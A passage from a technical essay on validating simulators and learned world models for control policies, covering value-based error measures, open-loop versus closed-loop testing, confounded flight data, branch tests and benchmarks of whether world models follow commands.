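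The same physical error can also be harmless in one state and serious in another. An altitude error of 20 feet hardly matters at 20,000 feet but can decide a fight just above the floor. Luo and colleagues therefore propose measuring errors by their effect on value, as g does. This measure also doesn't depend on units, whereas an average that mixes degrees and feet changes if you convert the feet to metres.

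When outcomes are random, a value-based error measure can favor the wrong simulator. Suppose a gust leaves the real aircraft in a state worth either 4 or 6, with equal probability, and a correct simulator does the same. If we compare one simulated outcome with one real outcome at a time, the correct simulator has an average squared error of 2. A simulator that always produces a state worth 5 has an average squared error of 1, so it looks better even though it leaves out the variation the gust causes. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that value-based training losses, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model or value function.

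Errors in actions that the policy never takes have no weight in the real-occupancy form, so they don't affect the policy's performance estimate. They may still have kept the developer from finding a better policy, as with the underrated push. Lobel and Parr show that, in the real system, the best policy from the simulator falls short of the best real policy by at most the sum of the two policies' gaps between simulated and real performance. Flights by the trained policy provide evidence only about that policy's gap.

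Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, examine what happens when an operator keeps recalibrating a simulator with data from the policy in use. If the results of an untried action drift, the operator cannot detect the change from those data, and over a long enough period the loss grows with the square of time. Their test case was a simulated fleet of vending machines.

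### Rare crashes

An expected score is an average over flights, so it can be nearly right even when the simulator misses the worst outcomes. Suppose a policy enters the region near the stall on one flight in a hundred, and the real aircraft crashes on one in five of those flights while the simulated aircraft always recovers. The real loss rate is one aircraft in 500 flights, and the simulated rate is zero. Yet the average score is wrong by at most 0.2 percent of the scoring range, and there is an 82 percent chance that 100 live flights would include no crash.

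Engineers can apply the lemma to the crash rate. If a crash scores 1, everything else scores 0 and there is no discount, then V(s) is the probability of crashing from state s. Near the stall, g is −0.2, because the simulator leaves out a one-in-five chance of a crash. The policy gets there on 1 percent of flights, so the lemma gives a gap of −0.002, which means the simulator misses the entire real crash rate of 0.2 percent. Similarly, As and colleagues keep safety costs separate from reward and limit them separately, so that a high reward cannot make up for a dangerous flight.

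Even region A, with its error of 0.001, might not be safe. If that error consisted entirely of missed crashes, the real aircraft would have a one in a thousand chance of crashing at each step. At 50 steps a second, it would have a 63 percent chance of crashing within 20 seconds. The total variation would also be 0.001 if the simulator got the probability of something harmless wrong by the same amount.

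A state that is rare for one policy may also be common for the next. Dann and colleagues warn that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. Luo and colleagues show how such a state enters the calculation when the data come from a similar but different policy. Writing κ for γ/(1 − γ), their bound on the gap is

κ × average error + κ² × δ × largest error,

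where both errors are differences in value, the average is over the states visited by the earlier policy, and δ limits how differently the two policies choose actions. With γ = 0.9, an average error of 0.01, a largest error of 1 and δ = 0.01, the terms are 0.09 and 0.81. The worst state contributes nine times as much as the average, even if the earlier policy almost never went there.

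## Why a simulator can pass open-loop tests and fail with the policy in the loop

Engineers often check a simulator with an *open-loop test*, in which they give it a fixed or recorded sequence of commands and compare its output with the real system's. The commands are set in advance, so they don't depend on the simulator's output. A policy in the loop reacts to that output, so a difference too small to notice in the test can change the policy's next command and may determine whether the aircraft is stable.

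### Two textbook pairs

Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, give a pair of systems that behave almost alike until someone closes the loop. They describe each by a *transfer function*, a formula in a variable s that stands for a differential equation. The first is

P₁ = 100/(s + 1),

which means that the output y obeys ẏ = −y + 100u, where u is the command. The second is

P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²).

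P₂ is P₁ with two short lags added, each of which takes about 25 milliseconds to pass on a change. P₁ could be a simulator whose designers treated the actuators as instantaneous, and P₂ could be the aircraft.

If both systems receive a constant command of 1, their outputs climb towards 100 over several seconds and never differ by more than about 4.5. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial for open-source control software, adds a little measurement noise to the first system's response, which makes it very hard to tell which system produced the data.

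Now let a controller set u = r − y, where r is the output it is trying to reach. This is *unit feedback*. With P₁ the equation becomes ẏ = −101y + 100r, and the output settles at 0.99r within about 50 milliseconds. With P₂ the loop is stable only if every solution of

(s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100 = 0

has a negative real part. Multiplying out gives

0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + 101 = 0.

With Routh's criterion, we can check whether the loop is stable without solving the equation. For a cubic with positive coefficients, the loop is stable exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the first and last. Here those products are 0.0532 and 0.0631, so the loop is unstable. The output swings about seven times a second, and the swings double in size roughly every half second.

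In the open-loop test, the output takes seconds to rise, so a 50-millisecond delay is barely visible. The feedback controller is designed to correct errors within hundredths of a second, and the same delay makes its corrections late enough to reinforce oscillations.

A controller with a lower gain would have been safe. If u = K(r − y), the loop with P₂ is stable by Routh's criterion as long as K is below about 0.84, and at K = 0.2 JuliaControl finds a reasonably well-damped response. This limit doesn't appear in the simulator, because the loop with P₁ is stable for every positive K, and a larger K makes it faster and more accurate. A training algorithm that rewarded quick, accurate tracking in P₁ would therefore tend to raise K past the point where the real system becomes unstable.

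Åström and Murray's other pair has the opposite property. It compares P₁ with

P₃ = 100/(s − 1),

or ẏ = y + 100u. Under a constant command, P₁ levels off at 100 while P₃ grows without limit. Under unit feedback the equations become ẏ = −101y + 100r and ẏ = −99y + 100r, so the outputs settle at 0.99r and 1.01r at nearly the same speed. A team that rejected P₁ as a simulator of P₃ because of the open-loop test would be throwing away a model that is accurate to about 2 percent with this controller.

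*Unstable Systems and Feedback* (Zames and El-Sakkary, 1981) introduced the *gap metric*, a measure of distance between systems that takes feedback into account, and showed that a feedback loop can tolerate exactly those modelling errors that are small in this metric. Glenn Vinnicombe's later version, the ν-gap, is the largest value, over all frequencies, of |P₁ − P₂|/√((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)), or 1 if the systems fail an additional stability condition. Where both systems respond strongly, the denominator is large and the difference counts for little, because feedback would suppress it. JuliaControl computes a ν-gap of 0.888 for P₁ and P₂ and 0.020 for P₁ and P₃. (Åström and Murray print 0.98 for P₁ and P₂, but their formula gives 0.888.) A controller that stabilizes one system with a margin of m, on a matching scale, also stabilizes every system within a ν-gap of m. Vinnicombe recommended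 staying below 1/3. These formulas are for linear systems, so an engineer could apply them to small movements around one flight condition but not to a whole dogfight flown by a neural network.

### The wrong region and the wrong measure

An open-loop test can mislead because it covers states that the policy does not visit, or because it measures error in a way that ignores feedback. Engineers need to know which has happened, because the first problem requires new data, while the second may only require analysing the same data differently.

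*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives an example in which the test's only fault is the region of states it covers. A simulated cart starts near the middle of a track with a small reward to the left and a large one to the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large one. The model being tested is exact except that it omits the wall. It passes if it reproduces N runs of the true cart under random commands. If a random run hits the wall with probability r, the test misses the flaw with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. With the wall 8 units from the middle, r was 0.0114, so a test of 40 runs would pass the faulty model 63 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of catching the flaw would require about 260 runs.

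A planner then used the faulty model to drive the cart. At each step it tried many command sequences in the model and carried out the first command of the best one. In every episode it drove right and stayed pinned against the wall. It earned 0.02 on average, while the same planner with the correct model earned 17.77. A single run of the planner on the true cart would have exposed the missing wall. Assuming models that change smoothly enough, Aguilar Martín also calculated where the random test could rule out an error as large as the wall's. That region contained only 1.9 percent of the states and actions that the planner looked up in the model.

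Even a test that covers the states the policy visits can mislead if it measures the wrong quantity. In the earlier formula δₜ₊₁ = aδₜ + e, the gap between simulator and reality depends on the one-step error e and on the factor a by which the loop multiplies an existing gap. A one-step test resets the simulator to the recorded state before each prediction, so it measures e but not a. In a replay test, the simulator starts once and runs under the recorded commands. Errors can then build up, but a describes the system without the policy's corrections. A policy can reduce a, as unit feedback does for P₃, or increase it, as the same feedback does for P₂.

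### An audit of a learned simulator

Both problems appear in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), which examines the Robotic World Model that Li, Krause and Hutter developed for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model is a *learned simulator*, a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from recent states and commands. The state consists of 45 numbers for the motion of the body and its 12 joints, and the robot receives new commands 50 times a second. During policy training, the network runs on its own predictions for 100 steps, or two seconds, at a time.

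Singh rebuilt the network and, before training anything, confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. The developers had released one 10,000-row recording, which turned out to contain ten 20-second episodes of a simulated robot trotting on flat ground. Singh trained models on some episodes and tested them on the rest, rotating them so that each episode was used for testing once.

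Singh compared two training methods. *Teacher forcing* has the network predict every step from the true previous state, while *rollout training* has it predict eight steps in a row from its own output. Singh also tried *pruning*, which sets a network's smallest weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. In the table below, "skill" is a model's advantage over a forecast that nothing will change.

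| | 1 step (0.02 s) | 24 steps (0.48 s) | 100 steps (2 s) | 368 steps (7.4 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of teacher forcing, relative to rollout training | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Skill kept after pruning 30% of weights | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

Teacher forcing would have scored better than rollout training on a one-step test, and the pruned network would have passed. Over two seconds, however, the teacher-forced model's joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees, compared with 3.4 for the rollout-trained model. Its position error was 0.84 metres over 1.5 metres of travel, compared with 0.51. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller position error than either model, at 0.45 metres. At 368 steps, the rollout-trained model was more accurate than the teacher-forced one on all ten test episodes.

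To find out why, Singh started two copies of a simulator from almost identical states and measured how fast the difference between them grew or shrank. The difference grew at 0.61 per second in models trained one step ahead and shrank at 0.43 per second in models trained on eight steps. At 50 steps a second, this means a is about 1.012 and 0.991, respectively. The released model amplifies differences even faster, at 0.70 per second, yet still predicts well, perhaps because it had about 750 times as much training data, which may have included these same episodes.

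#### Policies that left the data

Singh then trained policies in the simulators and ran them in a physics model of the robot, built by hand in MuJoCo, which stood in for the real machine. A policy trained in the released simulator fell in 10 percent of episodes. Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, although they had earned more reward in simulation (3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07). Part of that difference may come from a penalty. The released simulator has five prediction heads, and training subtracts from the reward when they disagree. The three rebuilt simulators had one head each and no such penalty.

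None of the 10,000 recorded rows contains a fall, so the network that predicts falls had no examples of them to learn from. The policies that fell in all 80 episodes in the physics model fell in at most 0.2 percent of episodes in their own simulators. Their simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator. The rebuilt simulators had done well on the test episodes, but those episodes contained no falls either, so better measures of error on the same recording could not have revealed the problem. Adding five heads and the penalty didn't solve it. One policy trained that way stood still, and another fell every time.

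*ProWorld* (2026) describes a milder version of this with robot arms, in which a learned video simulator predicted success rates that were too high for weak policies. On a line fitted to the results, a policy that never succeeds in reality would succeed 18 percent of the time in simulation. Adding recordings of failures to the training data lowered that figure to 11 percent.

#### More accurate simulators, worse policies

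Singh next generated 6 million steps of data in the physics model, including noisy and random motion, and trained new simulators on them from scratch. The best one predicted the physics model better than the released simulator did for up to two seconds. Singh then ran the developers' policy in both simulators; in the physics model, it had fallen in only 1 of 80 episodes.

| | Error at 1 step | Error at 8 steps | Error at 100 steps | Error at 368 steps | Episodes in which the developers' policy falls |
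|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released simulator | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
| New simulator | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

Singh later found that the new simulators had been trained far too briefly and with the wrong weights on some parts of the state. The comparison still shows that a simulator can have a lower error at 1, 8 and 100 steps even though a good policy cannot walk in it. Because of the training mistakes, the comparison doesn't show that training on more data is useless.

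In the final experiment, Singh avoided these mistakes by fine-tuning copies of the released simulator by small amounts on data from the physics model. All 18 copies tested predicted the physics model better than the original at one and eight steps. Yet 13 failed, meaning that most of the policies trained in them had a walking score below 0.15. On this scale, the developers' policy scores 0.942, standing still scores 0.069, and the two policies trained in the original simulator scored 0.610 and 0.573. Twenty steps of fine-tuning at the original learning rate were enough to make a copy fail. The three simulators with the lowest one-step error all failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

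Longer tests gave some warning, since only 2 of the 18 copies beat the original at 100 steps and only 2 at 368. But the rank correlation between 100-step accuracy and walking was 0.16, with a 95 percent interval from −0.34 to 0.65. A closed-loop test was the best predictor. Singh ran the developers' policy inside each simulator and recorded how well the policy followed its commanded speed and how much the five heads disagreed. Both measures had rank correlations of about 0.8 with the walking scores of the newly trained policies.

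That test needs a policy that people already trust, which a team building its first simulator may not have. It may also measure only how much each copy differed from its original simulator, since a larger difference could both make the developers' policy perform worse and harm the training of new policies.

Singh does not know why more accurate copies produced worse policies. One possible reason is that the heads disagreed more in most of the fine-tuned copies, and the penalty for disagreement may have kept policies from learning to walk even where the predicted motion was right. A conventional flight simulator has no such penalty, so this part of the result may not apply to aircraft.

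The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. Singh used no hardware, and a physics simulator stood in for reality. Singh set the rules for judging the main tests before running them, and the tests of whether any check predicts walking came out "not settled", first on 9 simulators and then on 19. The closed-loop test's success was a secondary result, and all 19 simulators descend from the same original. The reversal between short and long horizons is better supported, because the ten-episode result passed a rule Singh had fixed in advance and the reversal also appeared in two of the three other network designs tried.

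### Objective mismatch

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. Researchers in this field already knew that a model can be accurate without being useful. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Developers train the model to predict the next step, but they want it to help the agent earn high reward.

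One study trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Controllers tended to earn more reward when their models were more accurate on data from expert runs. There was no clear trend when accuracy was measured on data spread over the whole state space, because accuracy in states the controller never visits doesn't increase its reward.

Lambert and colleagues then took a cart model with which the controller earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering accuracy on the validation data. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy improved slightly. A model can therefore pass a one-step test on data from the controller's own runs and still nearly halve the controller's performance. Because the researchers searched for this model deliberately,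 the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces one like it.

Newer learned simulators have the same problem. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, fine-tuned a model for a task in which an agent pushes a block to a target, and tested it after each pass through the data. The first pass cut the one-step error by 32 percent and raised the success rate from 90.0 to 94.4 percent. The error kept falling over the next four passes, but the success rate did not improve. Across 15 saved models from three training runs, the correlation between one-step error and success rate was −0.010.

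Cheung and He separately measured success from starting positions that were rare in the training data, to check whether success had stopped rising only because the task was nearly solved. Success from these positions began at 80 percent, so it had plenty of room to rise, but it also stopped improving after the first pass. Their evaluation could not detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, so they may have missed a small benefit. Still, in this task, comparing one-step errors helped distinguish a poor model from a decent one but did not help in choosing among decent models.

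### What open-loop tests are good for

An open-loop test can isolate the cause of a mismatch because, when the simulator and the real system start from the same state and receive the same commands, any difference beyond noise comes from the simulator. If a policy performs worse in the aircraft than in simulation, the cause could be the flight model, the simulated sensors or the opponent's behaviour, and the policy's reactions mix their effects.

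Singh found that the released evaluation code gave the simulator each command one step late, a defect that short open-loop tests show clearly. The delay raised the simulator's one-step error by 55 percent and its 32-step error by 37 percent, but Singh could not detect an effect from 100 steps on. Kay and colleagues' corrections to the F-16 model also depended on open-loop comparisons.

Feedback can also hide an error that an open-loop test would find. Åström and Murray show that, for small errors, the relative error in the closed-loop response is S times the relative error in the system P, where S = 1/(1 + PC) and C is the controller. For P₁ under unit feedback, S is 1/101 once the output has settled. If a simulator had a gain of 110 instead of 100, its open-loop output would be 10 percent too high, but its closed-loop output less than 0.1 percent too high.

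The hidden error can matter for the next policy. P₁ and P₃ agree under unit feedback, but if the feedback gain drops to 0.005, P₁ is still stable and P₃ is unstable. Singh calls open-loop accuracy necessary but not sufficient. P₁ and P₃ show that it isn't always necessary for a single controller. The claim is closer to the truth for a simulator used in training, because the algorithm tries thousands of policies and some of them will react weakly.

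Open-loop tests are also cheap and safe. Engineers can replay one recorded flight through every new version of a simulator, and a human pilot can fly the flight being recorded, so no untested policy has to control an aircraft. Engineers can then reject bad versions before spending flight hours on paired trials of the same policy in the simulator and the aircraft. Singh recommends measuring the error at least eight steps ahead when rejecting versions, and never using that error to predict how well policies will walk.

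Better open-loop results sometimes come with better closed-loop ones. *Token-World* (2026) describes a learned simulator for robot arms that stayed accurate longer than an earlier one when given recorded commands. It also predicted policy performance better, with a correlation of 0.794 compared with 0.583 for the earlier simulator.

Engineers can check whether an open-loop measure is informative by comparing it with closed-loop results. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) does this for robot policies rather than simulators. Its measure is how strongly a policy's commands follow an error in the robot's reading of its own position. Among 16 policies of one type, those with lower values succeeded less often in closed loop (rank correlation 0.93). Because a low value looks like robustness, anyone relying on the open-loop test alone would have chosen the most fragile policy.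 After calibration on closed-loop runs of other policies, the measure could predict a new policy's success without running it.

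## Testing the simulator's response to the commands the policy gives

A recording can test a simulator only under the commands it contains, and a learned policy may give different ones. *Action-conditioned validation* tests whether the simulator responds correctly to the commands a policy gives in a particular state. Engineers compare the simulator's next state with the real one for a given state and action, so validation data may be inadequate even if they include every state the policy visits. Suppose the recorded flights and the policy's flights are both half slow and half fast, and the pilot and the policy each pull gently half the time and hard the other half.

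| | Slow, gentle pull | Slow, hard pull | Fast, gentle pull | Fast, hard pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flights | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Policy | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

The policy spends 80 percent of its time in combinations of speed and pull that nobody has recorded, but a planner who checked speeds and pulls separately would find a perfect match. With more variables, there are many more combinations to miss. Four state variables and two commands, each divided into five ranges, make 15,625 combinations. Coverage statistics, the subject of a later section, therefore have to treat states and actions jointly.

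### Confounding of state and action

In these recordings, the pilot pulled hard only when the aircraft was fast, so the effect of the pull is *confounded* with the effect of speed. An engineer therefore can't use the recordings to estimate each effect separately and then add the two to fill the gaps.

Suppose the nose-up acceleration y depends on the speed v, measured from some reference, and on the pull u:

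y = 0.2v + 1.0u.

Suppose an aircraft's real response is y = 0.2v + u, where v is the deviation from a reference speed and u is the size of the pull on the control. If the pilot always pulls in proportion to the deviation, with u = 0.5v, every recorded point satisfies y = 0.7v. A simulator that uses y = 0.6v + 0.2u matches all of these points exactly. But when a policy pulls by 2 units at the reference speed, where v = 0, the real response is 2.0 and the simulated one is 0.4.

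More flights of the same kind do not help. If the pilot's command is 0.5v + ζ, where ζ is the departure from habit, the two formulas differ by 0.8ζ, so only those departures can distinguish them. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, prove a general version for systems that are roughly linear around each state. The information in recorded data about a direction of command grows with the sum of the squared departures in that direction, so flights without such departures add none.

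NASA engineers met this problem on a modified F-15B fighter with canards, which are small control surfaces ahead of the wing. *Flight Investigation of Prescribed Simultaneous Independent Surface Excitations for Real-Time Parameter Identification* (Moes, Smith and Morelli, 2003) reports that under ordinary pilot inputs the canard angle was 93 percent correlated with the angle of attack. The ailerons and the differential movement of the tail surfaces were 100 percent correlated, so nobody could tell from those flights which of them was rolling the aircraft. The team also fitted a model to a recorded pitch manoeuvre twice, once with the canards' effectiveness predicted from wind tunnel data and once with the value measured in special test manoeuvres. At this flight condition the canards had less measured effect on pitch than predicted, but both versions matched the recording very well, so a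 simulator with either value could have passed a replay of that manoeuvre.

Morelli (2006), in *Practical Aspects of the Equation-Error Method for Aircraft Parameter Estimation*, studied how feedback affects parameter estimates in an F-16 simulation, where the true values were known. Increasing the feedback from pitch rate to the tail made the tail's movement more closely correlated with pitch rate, and the estimates got worse once this correlation exceeded about 0.9. Without measurement noise, Morelli could still recover the right values at a correlation of 0.99, but real flight data always contain noise.

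Like a pilot with fixed habits, a deterministic policy gives the same command whenever it observes the same thing, so the data show only what follows the commands it gives. This limitation does not matter for judging the simulator with that policy alone, but it does as soon as the developers retrain or replace the policy.

Varied commands can also mislead if they depend on something unrecorded. Suppose a pilot feels a gust lifting the nose and pushes the stick forward. If the recording omits the gust, the push will seem to have less effect than it did. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives two conditions for determining a command's average effect from logged data. The choice of command must be independent of the disturbance given the recorded state, and the log must include every command of interest at every state of interest.

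### Making the commands vary

Engineers can make commands vary independently of the state by adding test signals to them. On the F-15B, the flight computer added sine waves to the commands for six sets of control surfaces, using different frequencies for each set so that analysts could tell which surfaces caused each part of the motion. Estimates of how pitch depends on angle of attack settled about four seconds into a 15-second test. Moes and colleagues rated the pitch results excellent but found the roll and yaw results inadequate.

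None of these signals moved a control surface more than 1.6 degrees. The tests measured the response to small commands near steady flight, so they provide little evidence of the response when a policy holds the stick at its limit near the stall.

Feedback makes such tests harder because it suppresses the motion engineers want to see. In *System Identification of an Octocopter in Hover using Full-Harmonic Orthogonal Multisine Inputs*, Matt and Altamirano (2026) therefore added their test signals to the controller's output, just before the commands reached the eight motors. They gave every motor the same frequencies but repeated the manoeuvre with some signals reversed. With two motors, for example, the second run would reverse only the second motor's signal. Adding the results of the two runs then leaves the first motor's effect, and subtracting them leaves the second's. Skilled pilots can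 also supply useful variation, and Morelli (2024) reports that test pilots did so after only a verbal briefing.

For a learned policy, the most direct method is to add a small random perturbation to its own command, which keeps the test near the commands that matter. In the earlier example, suppose the noise in y is 0.5 and independent from sample to sample. Random changes of 0.1 units in the pull would measure the pull's effect with a standard error of 0.05 after about 10,000 samples, or 200 seconds at 50 samples a second. Changes of 0.5 units would need only 400 samples, or 8 seconds, but could take the aircraft outside its envelope if it is already near the edge. Perturbations also show only how the response changes close to the policy's command, so they can't validate the simulator's response to a very different command that a retrained policy might give.

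### Branch tests

A *branch test* repeats one state with different actions. If the response is f(s) + Ba near state s, then two actions a and a′ from that state give outcomes that differ by

y − y′ = B(a − a′).

The state's own contribution f(s) cancels, leaving only the effect of the action. A tester can then compare this difference with the simulator's.

Wu and colleagues used such pairs to test and train learned simulators, which many researchers call *world models*. On a simulated navigation task, a model trained on ordinary recordings scored 0.91 out of 1 at predicting the state. It scored −0.10 at predicting the difference between the outcomes of two actions, slightly worse than a constant guess. A version also trained on 1,000 pairs of branches, with one other change to its training, scored 0.98 and 0.69 on the two tasks.

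In another simulated world, 60 percent more ordinary data raised a planner's success rate at crossing between zones from 35 to 38 percent, while branches that added only 0.5 percent to the data raised it to 48 percent. Branches helped little on a task with a robot arm and a cube, where the action-difference score rose only from 0.00 to 0.06, perhaps because the effect of a movement depended on whether the gripper was touching the cube. When the pairs varied the commands in only some directions, the model scored 0.64 in those directions and 0.10 in the others. A branch test for a policy therefore has to include the kinds of command the policy gives.

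All of these tests ran in simulators, which can restore a state almost exactly. A real aircraft can only return to about the same speed, altitude and attitude. Wu and colleagues tested errors in the starting state up to 8.7 times as large as the typical effect of an action. The planner's success rate varied by at most 7 percentage points, but the error in the learned action response rose from 0.22 to 6.66. Imprecise branches may therefore be good enough for training a planner but useless for validation. Flight testers can reduce the problem by repeating each branch several times, in random order, and measuring how much the starting states vary.

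The branches must also share any conditions the instruments don't record. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), two plausible simulated futures don't isolate the effect of a decision if hidden background factors differ between them. In a simulator, a tester can replay the same gusts in both branches. In flight, the tester has to estimate the command's average effect over many pairs of runs. That average may be wrong for a particular aircraft if a hidden factor scales the command, as when a worn actuator delivers only part of the commanded movement.

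*Counterfactual World Models* estimates what another command would have done in the same gust by adding the model's predicted difference between the two commands' outcomes to the real outcome. On four simulated systems, this raised the share of variation explained from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent. The method could help investigators work out whether a bad command or bad luck caused a failure, but it can't validate the simulator that supplies the predicted difference.

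### Testing one policy step by step

Using these ideas, a team could test a flight simulator for one policy as follows.

1. Run the policy in the simulator many times and extract its commands together with the states in which it gave them. Sort them into cells, for example by angle of attack and strength of pull.
2. Collect real recordings from the cells that the policy uses most or where an error could cause a crash, and fly new tests where there are none.
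3. Reset the simulator to a measured real state at the start of a short window, perhaps half a second long.
4. Apply the real commands recorded during that window, without letting the policy recalculate them.
5. Subtract the real states from the simulated ones. Sort these differences, called *residuals*, by state and action, and compare them with the variation between repeated real runs.

The short windows keep early errors from pushing the simulator into other states. Sorting by state and action together is essential, as these invented average pitch-rate errors (in degrees per second) show.

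| | Gentle pull | Hard pull |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack below 15 degrees | 0.1 (600 windows) | 0.3 (300 windows) |
| Angle of attack above 15 degrees | 0.2 (90 windows) | 4.0 (10 windows) |

The average error overall is 0.21. Sorting the windows by angle of attack alone gives an average of 0.58 above 15 degrees, and sorting by pull alone gives 0.42 for hard pulls. Neither reveals the error of 4.0. Ten windows are enough to confirm that error if individual errors have a standard deviation of about 2, since the standard error is then about 0.6.

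NVIDIA's *Sim-to-Real Strategy 4* describes SAGE, software that does part of this work for robots. SAGE plays the same motion on a robot and in a simulator and compares position, velocity and torque at each joint. Its motions come from sources such as human operators and motion capture, but a team could instead use a sequence of commands from its policy.

### Delay, limits, command rate and memory

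Large residuals can come from timing errors as well as from errors in the simulator's aerodynamics. If a control surface moves at 60 degrees per second and its time stamps are 20 milliseconds late, its angle at a given time will be off by 1.2 degrees. Moes and colleagues corrected for delays in their aircraft's data network and measured the position of each surface at its actuator. Such measurements let engineers check separately how the command moves the surface and how the surface moves the aircraft.

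Actuator limits affect the response only when commands are large or fast enough. A control surface limited to 60 degrees per second takes a third of a second to move 20 degrees, however abrupt the command is. A simulator without that limit could pass every test with one-degree signals and then respond too quickly when a policy moves the stick from one stop to the other.

How quickly the commands change also matters. The F-15B tests contained no pitch signals above 1.5 hertz, so the data held no usable information above that frequency, and the fitted model stopped matching them there. A policy that acts 50 times a second can produce commands that oscillate at up to 25 hertz. Testers should replay its commands at the original rate, because smoothing them would remove some of the fast oscillations that need testing.

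The real system's response may also depend on history that the recorded state omits. NVIDIA warns that the hobby servos in one small robot arm have considerable backlash, or slack in the gears, which adds up along the arm. The effect of a small command then depends on which way the joint last moved. A flight control computer's response also depends on history, through the running totals it keeps to correct steady errors. Two windows with the same measured state and command can therefore end differently.

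One remedy is to feed the simulator the commands from just before the window, so that its internal memory matches the real system's. The learned simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) likewise predicts each video frame from a window of earlier frames and commands. If the residuals still depend on earlier commands, the simulator probably has the wrong memory or too little of it.

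### A simulator judged under two ordering policies

The best large-scale example of resetting a simulator to real states comes from retail. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulator with a year-long randomized trial of a learned ordering policy, covering about 20,000 products. The simulator replays real demand, prices and delivery times, and calculates how the policy's orders change the stock. The main test resets the simulator to the real state every week, and another runs it continuously from a single start.

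A slope of 1 in the table means the simulated quantities have the right scale, and a slope of 0.7 means the real ones were typically about 70 percent as large. R² measures how closely the individual values agree.

| | Slope, weekly reset | R², weekly reset | R², continuous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.70–0.71 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Deliveries | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Stock | 0.90–0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
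| Sales | 0.99–1.00 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The simulator was least accurate for the orders, which are the policy's own actions, and for the deliveries that follow from them. The team suggests that constraints in the real business may change orders after the policy issues them, much as an actuator limit changes a stick command, but it did not establish the cause. With the real orders, deliveries and sales as inputs, the simulator's stock equations reproduced the real stock with a slope of 0.95 to 0.96, so most of the error was in the orders and deliveries, not in the stock calculation.

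Wang and colleagues then ran the learned policy in the simulator for every product, including those that a baseline policy had managed in reality. The simulator was better calibrated for products that the learned policy had actually managed. They take this as evidence that a simulator's measured accuracy depends on the policy.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds because, for the baseline products, the paper compares simulated results of one policy with real results of another. Even a perfect simulator would have shown some mismatch. The paper acknowledges this and says that the comparison doesn't identify the mechanism. A cleaner test would be to run the baseline policy in the simulator for the baseline products. If calibration were still worse, the simulator itself would be less accurate under that policy.

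### Whether world models follow commands

Many recent world models generate video of what a robot will see after a command. The video can look convincing even if the robot in it doesn't follow the command. *WorldGym* (2025) noted that the usual measures of video quality do not capture the response to detailed commands, and instead compared generated and real videos under the same actions. Later that year, *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025) still described inaccurate action-following as an unaddressed problem.

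Newer tests vary the command directly. *UniAction* (2026) keeps the first frame and the text prompt fixed and changes only the action, for example by reversing a force, then measures whether the motion changes accordingly.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, ran a broader test called WorldEcho on six world models trained on expert demonstrations. The test has 1,750 command sequences across 50 simulated robot tasks. Some are the expert's own commands for the scene shown. The others are expert commands moved to a different starting state, expert commands with small changes, commands from learned policies, and samples from the wider range of feasible commands. For each sequence, the test compares the path of the robot's gripper in the generated video with its path in a physics simulator. Videos in which the picture breaks down receive a fixed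 penalty.

All six models did worse on commands that the expert had not given in that scene. Their error rose by 0.022 to 0.048 metres, well above the 0.0033-metre average error of the network that estimates the gripper's position from the video. Part of the rise came from a penalty for visual breakdowns, which became 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points more common. Without the penalty, the error still rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres. Training on a wider range of commands reduced the total error of every model. Motus improved the most, from 0.071 to 0.037 metres.

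Among the expert-trained models, Cosmos-Predict2.5 followed the commanded paths most accurately but came third after the penalty for visual breakdowns. WorldEcho's reference is also a simulator, so the test can't reveal errors that the reference and a world model share. The test scores the gripper's path, but *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) warns that a model can show plausible arm motion and still be wrong about whether the gripper touches an object or whether the object moves as commanded.

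Training a world model on alternative actions from the same state seems to improve how accurately it follows commands. *OnlineWM* (2026) reports that a combined action-accuracy score rose from 0.240 to 0.425 when a model learned from such alternatives and from actively chosen data. Chen and colleagues also trained their own model on a wider range of commands and on differences between paired actions, then used it to improve policies for four real robot tasks. Those policies succeeded in 78 of 100 trials, compared with 61 of 100 for policies improved with an expert-trained model called CtrlWorld. The two models differed in design and training method as well as in data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from following commands more accurately.

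## Sensor simulation at viewpoints the policy creates

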